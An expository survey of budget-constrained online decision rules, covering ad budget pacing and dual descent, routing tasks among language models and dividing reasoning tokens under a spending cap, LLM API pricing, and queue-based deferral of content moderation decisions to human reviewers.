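Without assumptions about the future, no rule can guarantee a result close to the hindsight optimum. Suppose an advertiser can buy only one opportunity. Today's is worth 1, and tomorrow will bring either one worth 4 or none. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

If the advertiser buys today with probability q and nothing comes tomorrow, it earns q on average. The best choice in hindsight would earn 1, so the advertiser's share of the hindsight optimum is q. If the better opportunity does come, the advertiser earns q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q, on average. The hindsight optimum is then 4, so its share is 1 − 3q/4. The two shares are equal at q = 4/7, which guarantees the advertiser an average of 4/7 of the hindsight optimum, or about 57%. Raising q lowers the second share and reducing q lowers the first, so no other probability guarantees as much.

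This share of the hindsight optimum, guaranteed for every possible sequence of requests, is called the rule's competitive ratio. If tomorrow's opportunity could be worth any amount, the best possible ratio would fall towards one half. Over ten days, if each day might bring an opportunity far better than all the earlier ones, it would fall to about one tenth.

*The Best of Many Worlds* (2020), a later version of Lu and colleagues' paper, proves that dual descent also has a competitive ratio for arbitrary sequences, apart from a loss that becomes small relative to the length of the period. The ratio depends on how scarce the budget is. If the target is $1 per auction and a purchase can cost up to $5, the ratio is one fifth. An advertiser who knew the best purchases and made each with probability one fifth would spend at most $1 per auction on average. Dual descent does nearly as well without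 knowing them. A guarantee of one fifth of the optimum is weak for an advertiser whose days are mostly alike.

The ratio can be higher when value and cost are the same. A platform that assigns advertising spaces and collects each advertiser's bids until that advertiser's budget runs out can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the hindsight optimum, or about 63%, if it can split each space among several advertisers. Without splitting, a rule that makes no random choices can't guarantee more than half. For more than a decade, researchers conjectured that a randomised rule could still reach 1 − 1/e. *The Competitive Ratio of Online Budgeted Allocation is Strictly Smaller than 1-1/e* (2026) proves that none can. The gap it establishes is only about 0.0001, so the result matters much more to theorists than to platforms.

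### Spending plans and past records

The auctions in a real day fall somewhere between independent draws and an arbitrary sequence. More people may be online in the evening than in the morning, and a platform can forecast this even if it can't predict individual auctions. According to *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025), platforms such as Meta and Google typically turn such forecasts into a spending plan, which recommends how much an advertiser should spend at each point in the day.

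Dual descent can follow a plan if the software replaces the constant target with the planned amount. In the first example, if the plan had allowed $2 for that auction instead of $1, spending $3 would have raised the price from 0.50 to only 0.60.

Stradi and colleagues prove that regret then grows no faster than √T divided by the smallest planned amount, even if the distribution of requests changes arbitrarily from one auction to the next. They scale costs so that the most expensive possible purchase costs 1. With 10,000 auctions and a smallest planned amount of 0.1, the bound is about 1,000, ignoring constants. With a smallest amount of 0.01, the bound rises to 10,000, which is the number of auctions, so it guarantees nothing.

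They offer two remedies for plans that set very small amounts for some auctions. If there are at most about √T of these auctions, the software can skip them and keep the original guarantee. Otherwise, it can cut every planned amount slightly (by 10% for 10,000 auctions) and cap the price. Regret then grows as T^(3/4), which is about 1,000 for 10,000 auctions.

These guarantees measure the software's regret against the best anyone could do while keeping to the plan on average, so they don't show that the plan is good. In the two-day example, an advertiser who planned to buy today would have no regret by this measure, even if the opportunity worth 4 came the next day. Stradi and colleagues also compare their method with spending that departs from the plan. Each unit of departure can add up to 1 divided by the smallest planned amount to the regret. If that amount is 0.1, a departure of 5 units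 could add up to 50.

The results also cover decisions whose value and cost are known only afterwards. The rule must then learn both which options are worthwhile and what the budget is worth. Regret still grows with √T if the plan contains no very small amounts, but it is measured against the best fixed mix of options, which is easier to match than a choice tailored to each request.

Another option is to work directly from past records. *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation* (Feng, Jiang and Wang, 2026) assumes one past observation for each period, such as a record of the same auctions a week earlier. One observation is too little to estimate what a single auction is likely to bring, but the errors mostly cancel over a day. If a valuable kind of user has a 50% chance of appearing in each of 10,000 auctions, the record will contain 5,000 of them, give or take about 50.

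When the record includes each opportunity's value, the method counts the requests of each kind and estimates how their values vary. It then calculates once what share of each kind to accept and sets a fixed threshold for each kind. Feng and colleagues prove that regret grows with √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, for any pattern of change during the day. Their proof covers several budgets at once and doesn't require them to be large.

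A record that lists the kinds of request but not their values may be no help. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and a budget for 500. The record shows that the first 500 will be of one kind and the last 500 of another. Values of the first kind are spread evenly between 1 and 2, but values of the second kind may lie either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The software has to decide how much to spend on the first kind before it sees any of the second.

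Feng and colleagues calculate that in one of these two cases the regret is at least a quarter of the number of requests, or 250. Their calculation assumes that accepted requests are average for their kind. A rule that accepted only the better half of each kind would lose about 125 in either case, and no rule can do better in both. The regret is therefore smaller than they calculate, but it still grows in proportion to the number of requests, which is what they set out to prove.

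The difficulty disappears if every kind of request has at least some fixed probability of appearing in every period, because the software can then learn all the values early. Under this condition, Feng and colleagues' most elaborate method recalculates its thresholds at every request from the remaining budget, and its regret grows only with the cube of log T. However, the constants are so large that, even with two kinds of request, their stated bound guarantees nothing until there are several million requests.

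Feng and colleagues give flash sales and breaking news as examples of sudden changes in demand. But their guarantees assume that the record comes from the same distributions as the current day, so last week's record would not prepare the software for an event nobody expected.

### Budgets that refill

So far, the budget could only shrink. But an advertiser may top it up during the campaign, and in other settings a resource may recover while nobody uses it. A server, for example, regains capacity when tasks end. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) assumes that every budget recovers by at least some minimum amount whenever the decision-maker does nothing.

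Their method is dual descent with a forced pause. Whenever a budget is too low to cover the most expensive possible request, the software spends nothing and keeps the price fixed until that budget has recovered. If it continued to update the price in the first example, five rounds without spending would lower the price from 0.70 to 0.20 or less, and the software would overspend as soon as it resumed.

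Let ρ be the starting budget per request and β the minimum recovery, both scaled so that the largest possible cost is 1. For independent draws, regret grows with √T/(ρ + β), so recovery helps most when the starting budget is small. For arbitrary sequences, Chiefari and colleagues guarantee a share (ρ + β)/(1 + β) of what could be earned with no budget limit, minus a loss that grows with √T. This benchmark is higher than the hindsight optimum.

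| Starting budget per request | Minimum recovery | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% |

The bottom row shows where the formula comes from. A rule that took the best action with probability 1/3 and otherwise did nothing would, on average, use at most 1/3 and recover at least 2/3 × 0.2 per request. Its net use would be at most 0.2 per request, which equals the starting budget per request.

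The software doesn't need to be given the recovery rate, although having it improves the constants. However, the budget must be certain to recover every time the software does nothing. This excludes a budget that the advertiser might top up next week and one that refills only at the end of the month. *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2024) deals with top-ups that arrive during the period in arbitrary sequences. To combine worst-case guarantees with better average performance, it divides the period into shorter frames and saves any top-up for a later frame, so the software never relies on money it hasn't received. The paper's competitive ratio holds only in the limit, as the number of requests grows.

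Many advertisers also set a return target, such as paying no more than $5 per sale on average. A cheap sale leaves room for a more expensive one later, so the target resembles a budget that some purchases refill. Unlike the budgets above, this one doesn't refill when the software does nothing. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extends dual descent to such targets by giving each one its own price. For independent draws, regret grows with √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The method never exceeds the budget, but it may miss the return target by a total that also grows with about √T.

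Running two prices at once is harder when separate teams control them, which Balseiro and colleagues say is often the case for budgets and return targets. They compare three arrangements. In a joint system, one formula combines both prices into a bid. In a sequential system, one service sets a bid to meet the return target, and another then lowers it to protect the budget. In the third, each service calculates its own bid, and the system submits the lower one.

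For independent draws, they prove that submitting the lower bid does about as well as the joint system, with regret and missed return targets both growing with the square root of the number of auctions. Under the sequential system, losses or violations can grow in direct proportion to the number of auctions. In a simulation based on auction data from a large platform, the sequential system missed the return target by a much larger percentage for a similar value. Separate teams can therefore manage two limits on the same decisions, but the results depend heavily on how they combine their answers.

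### Evidence from live advertising systems

Balseiro and colleagues call dual methods the workhorse of budget pacing. Several of these researchers worked at Google, which runs one of the largest advertising platforms, so their description is good evidence that platforms use dual methods. It is much weaker evidence of how much platforms gain from using them.

*HMAF* (2026) describes a two-month test on live traffic at Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. The older system used a PID controller, which adjusts spending according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The new system plans each day's spending from the latest traffic forecasts, using a method related to dual descent. Planning for roughly 100 million products takes about two hours on 20 machines. During the day, a PID controller makes small corrections around the plan.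 Stradi and colleagues' theory similarly uses feedback to correct a plan based on a forecast.

The test can't isolate the effect of the planning, because Meituan also changed how it selected and ranked advertisements. The older system also had something in common with dual descent. A price that rises with total overspending responds to accumulated error, as one part of a PID controller does, and Balseiro and colleagues cite work showing that dual methods include PID controllers as a special case.

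*An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising* (2025) compared the same bidding software with and without a spending planner for 1,000 advertisers on a large e-commerce platform. Each advertiser had the same budget in both versions. The researchers had trained the planner in a simulation, but found that opportunities to advertise varied more on the live platform, especially for advertisers with small budgets. They therefore made the planner more cautious for those advertisers. A simulation that understates variation is a particular problem for small budgets, because they leave the least room for errors to average out.

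Even a well-run test can exaggerate the benefit of a new pacing rule. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a platform whose existing rule already spends every campaign's full budget. If the platform gives half the campaigns a more aggressive rule, those campaigns may win auctions that the other half would have won. The new rule then appears to spend more of its budgets, but this advantage would disappear if every campaign used it. The guide recommends splitting each campaign's budget between the two rules instead. Splitting the users in the same way keeps the rules from competing in the same auctions. This design also makes small effects easier to detect, because a few very large campaigns can no longer skew the comparison by falling into one group.

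Platforms also have commercial reasons to limit such tests. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* explains that an untested rule puts advertisers' revenue at risk and that adding a competing method can mean rebuilding much of the auction system. Its live experiments therefore include only methods that had already passed internal checks, so it is hard to tell from them how dual descent would compare with the best alternatives.

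## Choosing language models under a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $100 a month to spend on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to language models from many companies. Some tasks are small repairs to a test, and others need changes across many files. Cheap models can handle much of this work, while stronger ones solve more of the hard tasks at a higher price. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and the developer learns how many tokens an answer used only after the model finishes it. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* to show how one unexpectedly long answer can consume money that later tasks need.

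How the developer should spend the money depends on whether all the tasks are known at the start. A list of 500 questions to answer overnight is a batch, and the developer can compare all the questions before spending anything. Tasks that arrive one at a time during the month form a stream, and the developer must decide how much to spend on each without seeing the next. A batch still has a shadow price, but software can calculate it from the list without forecasting demand.

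### Dividing tokens among a batch of questions

Suppose a batch has four questions that each need 400 tokens, and the budget is 1,000 tokens. An equal split gives each question 250 tokens, which is too few to solve any of them. Dropping two questions leaves 500 tokens for each of the others, which is enough to solve both.

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, propose a method called CLEAR for choosing which questions to drop. It assumes that tokens bring no benefit until the model has written enough to reach an answer. After that point the benefit rises quickly, levels off and eventually declines. For a question with threshold τ, the benefit of t tokens is

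benefit(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) if t is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

where α sets how steeply the benefit rises and β how soon it levels off. CLEAR charges the same price for every token in the batch. It gives each question tokens until one more would add less than the price, then checks whether the total benefit exceeds the total cost. If the difference, called the surplus, is negative, the question gets no tokens at all.

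For example, suppose α and β are both 0.01 and the price is 0.001 per token. A question with a threshold of 200 would get 278 tokens, for a benefit of about 0.36 and a cost of about 0.28. A question with a threshold of 400 would need 478 tokens for the same benefit, but the cost of about 0.48 would exceed that benefit, so CLEAR would drop the question.

CLEAR finds the price by starting with a guess and adding up the tokens it would allocate at that price. If the total is over the budget, CLEAR raises the price, and if tokens are left over, it lowers the price. The search is quick because it happens before the main model writes anything.

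Wan and colleagues predict a separate threshold for each question but use the same α and β for all, because the shape of a single question's curve is too hard to predict. CLEAR therefore gives every question with a threshold below some cutoff its predicted length plus the same extra allowance, and gives longer questions nothing. In the example, the cutoff is about 280 tokens and the allowance is 78. CLEAR also values every correct answer equally, so a developer whose longest question matters most would have to change the formula.

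The researchers tested CLEAR on two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. A small separate model predicted thresholds from the text of each question, after training on the lengths of solutions to school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Wan and colleagues drew four mixes of 500 test questions from MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AMC-23, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva, varying the shares of short and long solutions. The table shows the percentage of questions the smaller model answered correctly in two of the mixes.

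| Average tokens per question | Balanced mix, equal split | Balanced mix, CLEAR | Mostly easy mix, equal split | Mostly easy mix, CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 9.0 | 33.0 |
| 512 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 33.8 | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| 2,048 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

At 256 tokens, the gain was 5.2 percentage points in a mostly hard mix and 14.2 in a mix of very easy and very hard questions. Most of the gain comes from dropping questions. A simpler rule, which admits the questions with the shortest predicted solutions until the budget is used up, came within 0.4 points of CLEAR in all four mixes. Two other curve shapes did almost as well in a separate test. In that test, the equal split scored 5.4% on the balanced mix and CLEAR scored 19.4%, at the same average budget as the table's first row. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction.

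The gains were much smaller with the larger model, at most 2.4 points at 1,024 tokens per question and 0.6 at 4,096. At 4,096 tokens, dividing the budget in proportion to predicted length beat CLEAR in every mix. On programming tasks with a third model, CLEAR gained between 3.6 and 6.5 points over an equal split.

Another approach is to predict how the chance of a correct answer rises with each extra block of tokens. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a small DeepSeek model attempt each GSM8K question 100 times and forced an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256. They trained a predictor to estimate this rise for new questions from the model's internal activity before it starts writing. Allocating tokens by these predictions raised accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points over an equal split,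 more than half of what perfect foresight would have added.

These methods may look better on school word problems than they would elsewhere, because the benefit of further work can be much harder to predict on other tasks. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering*, studied 150 questions about company filings. A model first answered each question from one retrieved page, and the budget then allowed a second attempt on some questions, using five pages. Predictions explained 93% of the variation in how many tokens a second attempt used. But predictions of its benefit ranked a question that a second attempt would correct above one that it wouldn't only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

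With enough budget for a tenth of the second attempts, ranking questions by predicted benefit per token allowed 18 attempts, six of which corrected an answer. Ranking by predicted benefit alone allowed 11 attempts, one of which corrected an answer. A second model rated the answers 0.524 on average under the first ranking and 0.490 under the second. Perfect knowledge of token use and benefit would have raised the average to 0.584. Most of that gap came from poor predictions of benefit, so precise estimates of token use are of limited use if the developer can't tell which questions would benefit. With enough budget for half of the second attempts, both rankings did worse than a simple rule based on how clearly the best page stood out in the search.

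### Choosing a model for each task in a stream

When tasks arrive one at a time, there is no full list from which to calculate the price. Qin and colleagues' router, a program that chooses which model to call for each task, starts with a price and adjusts it as it spends money.

When a task arrives, the router estimates each model's chance of solving it. A task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others, so each result improves both a shared estimate of difficulty and an estimate of the strengths of the model that was used. The router then adds a bonus for models with few results on similar tasks. Without the bonus, a good model that failed its first few tasks by chance could go unused for the rest of the month.

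The router also makes a cautious estimate of the cost. The length of the prompt and the price per token are known in advance, but the length of the answer is not, so the router estimates the chance that the answer will exceed each of a few fixed lengths. Suppose these chances are 60% for 500 tokens, 25% for 1,000 and 8% for 2,000. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of underestimating the cost, the router bases its estimate on an answer of 2,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the estimate is 2 cents plus the cost of the prompt.

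It combines the two estimates into a score,

score = estimated chance of success − price × cautious cost / task allowance

and calls the model with the highest score. The allowance starts from an equal share of the remaining money, so $100 for 1,000 tasks gives 10 cents each. Suppose a cheap model has a 60% chance of success and a cautious cost of 4 cents, and a strong one has an 85% chance and a cautious cost of 20 cents. At a price of 0.1, the cheap model scores 0.56 and the strong one 0.65, so the router calls the strong one. At a price of 0.3, the scores are 0.48 and 0.25, and the cheap model wins.

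After each call, the router raises the price if the call cost more than planned and lowers it otherwise, much as in the multiplicative version of dual descent. It adjusts the allowance more slowly, using a running average of recent costs, so that a series of cheap tasks frees money for later ones.

If the answer is wrong, the router recalculates the scores and retries only if the best one reaches a required margin. A retry costs more because the prompt now includes the failed answer, and the failure suggests that the task is hard. In the experiments, the margin was 0.02 or 0.03 after a first failure within the allowance, and it rose to at least 0.27 once a task had used one and a half times its allowance. A retry with a score of 0.17 would go ahead in the first case but not in the second. The router always makes a first attempt while money remains, so the rule for saving the budget affects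 only the choice of model and retries.

Retries can waste a lot of money. In an experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the router failed to solve about 25% of the questions it attempted at the largest budget, and these accounted for 54% of its spending. At a budget of 5 cents, removing the margin test reduced the number of solved questions from about 130 to 63.

### Why average cost misleads

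The router needs a cautious cost estimate because Qin and colleagues assume that service stops once total spending reaches the budget, although the answer that crosses the limit still counts. In their example, an erratic model always succeeds and costs 1 unit with probability 0.8 and 9 units with probability 0.2, or 2.6 on average. A steady model succeeds 75% of the time and always costs 4. The erratic model has a higher success rate and a lower average cost, so a rule that compares averages will choose it whatever price the rule puts on spending.

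With a budget of 7.5 units, however, a single answer from the erratic model that uses many units ends service. The table compares using the erratic model for every task with using the steady model for the first task and the erratic model for the rest.

| Tasks left | Expected solutions, erratic model throughout | Expected solutions, steady model first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
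| 8 | 4.16 | 3.70 |

With two tasks left, the erratic model is better because there is little later work to protect. With five, it is better to start with the steady model, because the first task then poses no risk to the other four and the remaining 3.5 units are still enough for four calls that use few units. With eight, the erratic model is better again, because the steady model's 4 units would have covered several more of those small calls.

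A cautious cost estimate helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If only the number of tasks changes, the router's initial price per dollar only rises as that number grows, so the router could switch from the erratic model to the steady one but not back. Qin and colleagues also give two cases in which the erratic model has the same average and cautious costs. The best first choice still differs, because one call has a 20% chance of ending service in one case and a 5% chance in the other.

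The effect also appears in RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 queries with stored answers and costs from 11 models. Qin and colleagues ran the same router with its cautious cost estimate and with a prediction of average length. With a $5 budget, the cautious version reached all of the roughly 29,200 test queries and scored about 15,990 points (a fully correct answer earns one point). The version using averages ran out of money after an average of about 27,560 queries and scored about 14,770. With $40, both versions reached every query, and the one using averages scored slightly higher.

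Finer predictions of length didn't help either. Dividing the possible lengths into more intervals makes the estimate more precise, but the router then has to estimate more probabilities from the same number of calls. Qin and colleagues prove that the excess in the cautious cost estimate has two parts. When the number of intervals doubles, one part halves and the other grows slowly. They used four intervals. With 16 or 32, the router solved fewer tasks, and on GPQA the actual cost exceeded the estimate more often than the chosen risk allowed.

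### How many tasks the router solved

Qin and colleagues tested the router on 400 competition mathematics problems from MATH500 and 358 questions from GPQA. The router could choose among five inexpensive models and make up to four attempts at each task. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over five runs, alongside the result for the best of three other routers that also take the budget into account.

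| Test and budget | Qin and colleagues' router | Best budget-aware rival |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, $0.025 | 216.2 | 100.8 |
| MATH500, $0.60 | 387.0 | 384.4 |
| GPQA, $0.025 | 85.0 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, $1.00 | 268.6 | 264.0 |

The advantage is large only when the budget is very small. At $1.00 on GPQA, a router that ignored the budget solved 269.4 problems, slightly more than any other method. The result for MATH500 at $0.025 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 84 problems.

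These budgets leave out the cost of preparing the routers. Every router started with records from separate training tasks, including 100 MATH500 problems that the budget-ignoring router had attempted without a spending limit. Since that router solved only 31 test problems with the tightest budget, $0.025, preparation probably cost several times that amount. The comparison is fair because every router had the same records, but a developer with only $0.025 couldn't have reproduced it.

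On RouterBench, where each query allowed only one call, the router had the highest average score at 10 of 14 budgets. It led at all eight budgets up to about $5.34 and was never more than 2.8% behind the leader at the other six.

Qin and colleagues also simulated streams of 1,000 tasks with three artificial models, simple enough for them to calculate the best possible policy. The router solved 92% to 98% as many tasks as that policy. When money was tight, the router relied too much on the strongest model. In one such setting, it reached only 436 tasks before the budget ran out, while the best policy reached 573.

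Qin and colleagues report that their router solved 682 of 844 programming problems from LiveCodeBench for $0.81, while OpenRouter's automatic router, at its default setting, solved 623 for $22.86. The $0.81 excludes the unreported cost of preparing their router on another 211 problems. The automatic router needed no such preparation from the user, though its developers had trained it beforehand. It also has a cost-saving setting, which suits a developer with little money better than the default.

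| Router and setting | Recorded spending | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' router | $0.81 | 682 | 0.12 cents |
| Automatic, cost-saving, stopped at the same budget | $0.81 | 372 | 0.22 cents |
| Automatic, cost-saving, all problems | $1.62 | 732 | 0.22 cents |
| Automatic, default, all problems | $22.86 | 623 | 3.67 cents |

At the same recorded spending, the new router solved 682 problems against 372, a much smaller advantage than in the headline comparison. With twice the money, the cost-saving setting solved more problems than either. The cost of preparing the router could also change the ranking for a single batch of work. Preparation would add about $0.40 if the 211 problems each cost the cost-saving setting's average, or about $5.70 at the default setting's average. A developer who used the router for many months could spread this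 cost, but might have to prepare it again as models and prices changed.

Each figure comes from a single run. At the four larger budgets, the new router solved between 615 and 710 problems, fewer than the 732 solved with the cost-saving setting. Failed connections and account credit issues affected all four of those runs, in two cases for 137 calls, so the results are weak evidence of which router chooses better when the budget is large.

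### Learning which model works while the budget shrinks

Preparation uses up some of the budget because the router has to run a model on a task to find out how well it does. It gets no result for the models it didn't run. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and must decide how often to try each one. In a version called "bandits with knapsacks", each play also uses some of a limited resource, and the game ends when the resource runs out.

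Under a fixed budget, the learner should look for the best mix of models, because a mix can solve more tasks than any single model. Suppose a developer has $10 for 100 similar tasks. A cheap model costs 5 cents per task and solves half of them, and a strong one costs 20 cents and solves 90%. Using only the cheap model solves 50 tasks and leaves $5 unspent. Using only the strong model solves 45, because the money runs out after 50 tasks. Giving about 33 tasks to the strong model and 67 to the cheap one solves about 63.

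At the best mix, moving a task from the cheap model to the strong one costs an extra 15 cents and adds 0.4 solutions, so the shadow price is about 2.7 solutions per dollar. At that price, the two models have equal scores. But the developer doesn't know the success rates at first, and 20 trials of each model would cost $5, half the budget, and still be too few to measure the rates precisely.

The usual approach is to keep trying an uncertain option until the evidence rules out that it is the best. A tight budget discourages this. Qin and colleagues' router uses optimistic estimates of success and cautious estimates of cost, so it may rarely try an expensive model for which it has little data. Their proof covers only the cost estimate and doesn't bound how many tasks the router will fail to solve. The experiments also depart from the proof's assumptions, for example by using the same preparation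 data to set the length intervals and to estimate the probabilities.

### Setting prices before token use is known

A model provider faces a similar problem. It has to quote a price before it knows whether the customer will accept and how much compute the answer will use. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (Wong, 2026) defines each offer as a combination of a price, a standard or premium model, and a token limit. The provider can also choose not to make an offer.

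Wong's method gives each scarce resource, such as general computing or premium-model capacity, its own shadow price. For each type of request, it scores every possible offer by taking the expected revenue and subtracting the expected resource use, valued at those prices. It then makes the offer with the highest positive score among those that would fit the remaining capacity even if the answer reached its maximum length. For example, an answer with a 4,000-token limit may use 500 tokens on average. The offer's score is then based on about 500 tokens, but the provider must have capacity for 4,000 before making the offer.

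This reservation prevents the provider from exceeding its capacity, whereas the developer's last call can exceed the budget. Counting every offer at its worst-case use would also keep the provider within capacity, but it would leave much of that capacity unused. Near the end of the period, an offer with a shorter limit may be the only one that still fits.

A provider may have predictions of demand and token use from a trial or from earlier customers. Wong assumes a known limit ε on the error in these predictions, with revenue and resource use scaled from 0 to 1. The method uses only values that are consistent with both the predictions and the results of actual sales. For T requests and J combinations of request type and offer, the regret from imperfect knowledge grows with the smaller of Tε and √(JT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 6,000 requests and 48 combinations, √(JT)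 is about 537. An error limit of 0.02 gives Tε = 120, so the predictions limit the regret more than learning from sales does. At 0.18, Tε is 1,080, so learning from sales limits it more.

Wong's simulation used these numbers of requests and combinations. At the larger error limit, the combined method earned 94.8% of what it earned with perfect knowledge of average demand and token use. Relying on the predictions alone earned 90.8%, and learning without them earned 82.5%. With an error limit of 0.10, the predictions alone did slightly better than the combined method, because trying out offers reduces revenue. A rule that used the predictions but ignored shadow prices earned only 41.2%. It sold the premium capacity too early and then made no offer for about two thirds of requests, even though it had used only 56% of general computing capacity.

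This study uses only artificial demand, and each customer appears only once. Real customers could wait for a lower price or split a long task into several cheap ones, which would bring back the problem of people adapting to the rule.

### Conditions for using the router

Qin and colleagues assume that the developer knows how many tasks will arrive in a month. If the router is set to spend $100 on 1,000 tasks and 2,000 arrive, it will have spent nearly all the money halfway through. If only 500 arrive, it will have chosen cheap models to save money for tasks that never came. The developer could use a forecast instead, but the router has no way to revise it after an unusually busy first week.

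The router also needs immediate feedback on whether an answer is right. In the MATH500 and GPQA experiments, another language model compared each answer with the correct one, which a developer with a real question doesn't have. The recorded spending didn't include the cost of this checking. Programming is the easiest real case because automatic tests can check the result, but tests often miss mistakes. If they pass a faulty answer, the router counts it as a success, moves on and learns to favour the model that wrote it.

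Benchmark tasks also arrive in an arbitrary order and count equally when solved. In practice, a developer may have several urgent tasks in one week, and one task may be worth more than all the others combined. The router could multiply each chance of success by the task's value, as the reviewer does with audits, but someone would have to supply that value. An agent that approves its own spending should not supply it, since it could justify any retry by calling the task important.

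For writing, analysis or code review, there may be no automatic check. Qin and colleagues suggest using a trained model as a judge and allowing for its errors, but leave this to future work. If a person checks each answer instead, the model with the lowest price may no longer have the lowest cost per correct answer. Suppose each check takes five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, or $5. A model that costs 4 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $8.40 per correct answer, while one that costs 20 cents per attempt and succeeds 85% of the time costs about $6.12.

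## Human review queues for automated decisions

A large social platform receives far more posts than people could read. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms therefore use a classifier, a program that estimates how harmful a post is, to decide at once whether the post stays up. The classifier also sends doubtful posts to reviewers, who can overrule it. Researchers call passing a decision from an automated system to a person "deferral".

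Unlike the developer with $100 a month, who could save unspent dollars for later tasks, a platform can't save unused review time. But it can keep posts waiting, and the queue gives review time a shadow price. If a reviewer is free and no posts are waiting, checking one more post delays no others, so the shadow price is zero. If 20 posts are waiting, adding one more delays every post that arrives before the queue next empties, so any wrong decisions on those posts stand for longer.

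### A queue that grows by two posts an hour

Suppose a classifier flags 12 posts an hour for review and reviewers check 10. The queue grows by two posts an hour. After five days it holds 240 posts, so a newly flagged post waits a day. If most people who see a post do so within a day, reviewers now reach it too late to protect most of them.

Raising the threshold as the queue grows prevents this. Suppose the platform flags a post when the classifier has at least a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the chances for the 12 flagged posts are spread evenly from 20% to 50%. The platform now raises the threshold by one percentage point for every four posts waiting.

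| Posts waiting | Threshold | Posts flagged per hour | Change in the queue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12 | +2 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 11 | +1 |
| 20 | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 27.5% | 9 | −1 |

The queue settles at 20 posts, a wait of two hours, but the classifier now decides two more posts an hour without review. Its chance of error on these is between 20% and 25%, so about 0.45 wrong decisions an hour go uncorrected, leaving some harmful posts up and some harmless ones removed. Skipping review of any other two flagged posts would let through more errors, though not necessarily more harm, since one mistake may reach far more people than another. A platform that could estimate harm would base the threshold on that estimate instead.

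A fixed threshold of 25% would also flag as many posts as reviewers could handle in an average hour. But if only 80 posts arrived per hour, it would flag eight and leave reviewers with time to spare, and if 120 arrived, the queue would again grow by two an hour. The queue-dependent rule would lower the threshold to 20% at 80 posts per hour. At 120, the threshold would settle at 29%, with about 37 posts waiting.

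This rule resembles dual descent. Each flagged post adds one to the queue and each review removes one, so the queue's length is a running total of overspending. The slope corresponds to the step size. Raising the threshold by a full point for each waiting post would cut the average queue in the example to five, but a rule that steep would overreact to brief surges and might leave reviewers idle soon afterwards.

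### Deciding which posts to review

Lykouris and Weng model three decisions: whether to keep a post up, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post to review next. The classifier has access to a post's type, such as text or video, but only a reviewer can tell whether a particular post is harmful. A wrong decision adds to the total loss in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime ends.

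Suppose first that the platform knows how harmful each type tends to be. It keeps or removes all posts of a type, whichever costs less on average. Let r be the average cost per period of that choice, and ℓ the post's lifetime. An immediate review would save r × ℓ. The platform admits the post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β is 1/√(K × longest lifetime) and K is the number of types. Suppose there is only one type, with an average cost of 0.5 per period. With a lifetime of 100 periods, the platform admits a post as long as no more than five are waiting. With a lifetime of 10,000, the limit is 50, so a lifetime 100 times as long justifies a queue only ten times as long. For the third decision, the platform multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, and reviewers take the oldest post from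 the type with the highest result.

Platforms have typically flagged posts for review when their average harm is close to zero, treating these as borderline. Lykouris and Weng object that the average doesn't show how much posts of the same type differ. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 and the other half do good of 0.1. The average harm is zero, and keeping them all up allows 0.05 of avoidable harm per post. In another type, one post in five does harm of 3 and the rest do good of 2. The average harm is −1, but keeping them all up allows 0.6 of avoidable harm per post, so a review is worth 12 times as much.

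Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but reviews every admitted post without delay. They prove that the rule's average regret per period grows with the square root of the longest lifetime. If the classifier decides every post, regret can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime. The same can happen if every post goes to reviewers, because the queue grows until most reviews come too late. A fixed threshold can do as badly as the classifier alone if every post falls just below it. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic stationary policy (one that makes no random choices and doesn't change over time) can improve on square-root growth in every setting.

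The benchmark can move review capacity only within a limited window of time, and the guarantee weakens as that window grows. Without this limit, the comparison would be unfair, because the benchmark would have no losses even if all the posts arrived in January and all the reviewers in June, months after the posts had expired.

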